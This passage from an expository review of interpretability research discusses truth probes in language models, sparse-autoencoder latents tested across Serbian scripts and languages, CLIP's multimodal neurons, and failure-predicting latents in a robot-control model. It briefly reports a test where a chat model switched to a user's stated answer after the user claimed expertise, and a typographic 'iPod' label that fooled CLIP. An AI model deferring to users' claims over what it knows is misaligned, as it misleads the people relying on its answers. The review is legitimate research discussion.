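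Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of truth probe on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first, trained on labelled statements about several topics, was right on 81–83% of scientific facts it had not seen, but on only 37–41% of their negated versions. Adding the affirmative facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

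The second method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses no truth labels. The probe gives a number p to a statement and a number q to its negation, and training reduces

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. If "The earth is flat" gets 0.01 and its negation gets 0.99, the total is 0.0001. But a probe that gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it gets the same total for each pair. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes usually learned something like this, and their accuracy was only 50–57%.

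Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a probe could handle negation and still track common belief instead of truth. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and common belief is right about most of these. Suppose it is right about 980 of 1,000 statements. A probe for common belief would then be 98% accurate. If the researchers labeled the other 20 according to popular opinion, that probe would score 100%, while a perfect truth probe would score 98%. Mistaken labels are a real risk, since one of the datasets included the claim that humans have five senses. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their uncontroversial statements couldn't separate truth from common belief.

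### Whether truth probes generalise

Later studies mostly report a probe's *AUROC*, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gives 0.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failures on negation to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although an AUROC as low as 0.51 would have counted as better than chance.

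A similar change happens between the layers of a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, placing false ones above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds. The early probes may have tracked whether the city and country were closely associated, which adding "not" doesn't change. Marks and Tegmark had raised this possibility.

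The same study found a different kind of failure on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. The probe may still track truth on other statements, because a score near 0.5 doesn't suggest that it tracks some rival property, as a score near 0 would. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations carried information about whether those statements were true, though not along the direction found with the shorter lists. Wording also mattered. Adding a question to the prompt about whether a statement was correct made the directions for simple facts about cities almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

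Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have truth directions of varying generality. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, probes transferred well among five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, moral judgments and facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." No event in the world makes the Frodo statement true, so a direction that works for both fictional and empirical statements can't simply track how the world is. It might track what is true in the relevant world or story, or what is written in reliable texts.

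The probes mostly failed when the social setting changed. In one test, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after the user had claimed expertise and stated an answer. Probes for the other kinds of truth could barely distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its original answer (AUROC of about 0.55). The same kind of probe did somewhat better on this test in the base model, before its training as a chatbot, than in the chat model (0.74 compared with 0.62).

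In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing as asked should score near 1. The probe again scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

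Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on all of them. This shows that a single direction can fit every set of labels, but the model may not use that direction. Adding this general direction to the activations slightly worsened the model's answers, while adding directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

Informed people agree about most of these statements, so transfer between them doesn't rule out common belief. Arithmetic is a partial exception, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether 83 × 47 is 3,901. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe of a middle-to-late layer, trained on single arithmetic operations, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities. That probe can't have learned from popular opinion about each calculation, but it could still track what people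 would conclude if they checked.

A direct test would use four groups of statements: true and believed, true and rejected, false and believed, and false and rejected. With 100 statements in each group, a feature for truth and a feature for common belief would differ on 200 of 400, instead of 20 of 1,000. But a model trained on text usually learns about an unpopular truth because some people assert it. A feature active on such truths might therefore track what scientists accept, another of the alternatives to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann list. Researchers can include cases where scientists were wrong, but they can't label a statement correctly if nobody yet knows whether it is true. Fine-tuning on people's judgments can also strengthen features for what those people believe.

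### One sentence in two scripts

Tests that keep the meaning fixed are easier to control. Serbian is especially suitable because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing a word. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out that the same sentence becomes an entirely different sequence of tokens in each script, so no single token can explain why a latent responds to both.

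Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, collected 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. For each, the dataset also includes a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran these through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is

J = (latents active on both) / (latents active on at least one)

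If each text activates 12 latents and they share 9, then J = 9/15 = 0.6. The averages across all layers were:

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
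| All of these and the meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

Some latents evidently respond to meaning, since texts that share only their meaning overlap in their latents three times as much as unrelated texts do. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reached 0.57.

Karne then tested the automatic labels of individual latents. The test included only latents that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject rather than a form of writing. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on the Serbian versions. In layer 16, the latents were inactive in 20.8% of cases for Latin script and 21.3% for Cyrillic. In layer 53, they were inactive in 25.6% of cases for Latin script and 34.6% for Cyrillic, but only 7.3% for English paraphrases. For example, a latent labelled "Olympic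 athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

The comparison with English exaggerates the gap, because Karne chose latents that were already active on the English originals. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of writing most common in training, and cites an estimate that Serbian web text is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. *One Language, Two Scripts* instead describes the two as nearly equally common in everyday life. Neither description is based on Gemma's training data, so Karne's explanation remains tentative. Karne also notes that a more general latent may have been active where the specific one was not. If so, the network could still represent that the sentence is about an athlete.

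This latent has a gap in its activation set, like the "starts with S" latent that was inactive on "short". It seems natural to say that it represents Olympic athletes but sometimes fails to detect them. Even a latent that never missed a translation would not necessarily track the facts, because the sentence about the skier has the same meaning in all four forms whether or not the skier ever competed.

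Latents that respond to a concept in several languages don't always have sensible labels. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, described concepts such as "author" in English, French and Chinese. They compared the active latents for pairs of concepts and tested whether greater similarity correlated with 174 known matches. The correlation was 0.09 for short English descriptions and 0.39 when they kept only the latents that English and French shared. But for "author", the latents shared by English and Chinese had labels about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". Either these labels were wrong, or the latents carried information about the concept without any one of them representing it.

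### The word "iPod" on an apple

Researchers can also keep the subject fixed and change the medium. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with their captions, and found neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and a picture of the word "spider". These images have few shapes or colours in common, so the neuron can't simply be detecting a visual pattern.

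Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified a picture of it as an iPod. The features behind this answer misrepresented the picture if they represent that an iPod is present, but were correct if they represent the subject of iPods, because the picture does contain a reference to iPods. An active "horse" feature therefore comes close to meaning "there is a horse here" only in a network that can't read text in pictures.

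CLIP's training supports the second interpretation. A picture that contains the word "iPod" probably has a caption that mentions iPods, whether it shows the device, its box or an advertisement. Responding to all of these would have helped CLIP find the right caption. A researcher could test this further with captions that mention the same subject but make different claims, such as "an iPod on a table" and "an apple with the word 'iPod' on it". The feature would seem to stand for the subject if strengthening it favoured both captions equally, and for the presence of the device if strengthening it favoured only the first.

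### Features and a robot's success

A robot's task has an outcome that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, whereas captions and sentences give no independent record of what happened. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that receives a camera image and an instruction and controls a robot arm. They ran it 500 times on ten tasks in a simulator, which recorded success in 51.6% of runs. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on activations from the model's first layer.

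A simple classifier used these latents to predict whether a run would fail. To test whether it could do so while success was still possible, the researchers restored saved states of the simulator and ran the model four more times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment after which at most 10% of these continuations ever succeeded. Before that point, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71, so the latents carried some information about failures that were still avoidable.

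Rogers and colleagues also looked for single latents associated with the outcome. For each latent, they found the 30 runs in which its average activity over 40 steps was highest at its peak. Only 1 of the 30 runs for latent 480 succeeded, compared with 28 of 30 for latent 1578.

These figures need to be judged against the difficulty of the task. Three other "failure" latents also had only one success among their top runs, but all those runs came from a task that involved putting two coffee pots on a stove, where only 6 of 50 attempts succeeded. A random selection of 30 of those 50 attempts would include at most one success about 3% of the time, so some of the 2,048 latents searched could easily reach that level by chance. The results for latents 480 and 1578 are more persuasive because their top runs covered four and three tasks, although many of the runs for latent 480 may also have come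 from the coffee-pot task.

The automatic descriptions of when latents became active varied in accuracy. They predicted activity on new video clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other latents. One latent was described as active when an open gripper approached a pot, but that description scored 0.42, slightly worse than chance.

Even a strong association with failure would not mean that latent 480 represents failure. In the coffee-pot task, it was highly active when the gripper stayed almost still near a pot. If it were active in a run that later succeeded, the content "the gripper is stuck here" could still be correct, but "this run will fail" would be wrong. Rogers and colleagues describe the latents as markers of outcomes rather than causes, and did not intervene on them. The first layer has done little processing of the image, so the latent more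 plausibly represents the present scene than a forecast.

### What cameras, tools and retrieval change

If a network receives camera images as well as text, an experiment can keep the sentence "The cup is on the shelf" the same while changing whether the image shows the cup there. The network can then have a feature that is active only when the cup is on the shelf. Wording can't explain the change in the feature's activity because the sentence stays the same, and common belief is an unlikely explanation because nobody else needs to know where the cup is. However, the feature might represent a cup-shaped part of the image rather than the cup itself.

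Tools can provide a similar connection to present facts. Suppose a language model can request a reading from a thermometer outside a window. The reading arrives as text, such as "18°C", but it depends on today's weather rather than on what people wrote before training. A researcher could warm the thermometer with a hand while the air stayed at 18°C. A feature that followed the false reading might represent the reading, or it might represent the air temperature and be wrong. If the model also had a camera that showed frost on the ground, and the feature stayed low despite a high reading, it would be less plausible that the feature represents only the reading.

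*Retrieval* systems find documents and add them to the model's prompt. Bao and colleagues report that their truth probes also work when the relevant knowledge comes from outside the model. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and others, who found that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. So a researcher could supply a false document that puts Paris in Spain, then probe "Paris is in Spain". If a feature became active, it would seem to depend on the document, and if it stayed inactive, it would seem to depend on what the model learned in training. But the document may be more accurate than what the model learned, for example if a country has moved its capital since training. Retrieval can therefore make a feature covary more closely with current facts, even if the feature represents only what the sources state.

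None of these tests provides a standard of correctness. If a camera network's "cup" feature activates when someone tapes a life-size photograph of a cup to the shelf, we face the same choice as with the "horse" feature and the dim picture of a cow. Adding a depth sensor might stop the feature from responding to photographs, but we would face the same choice with a plastic replica.
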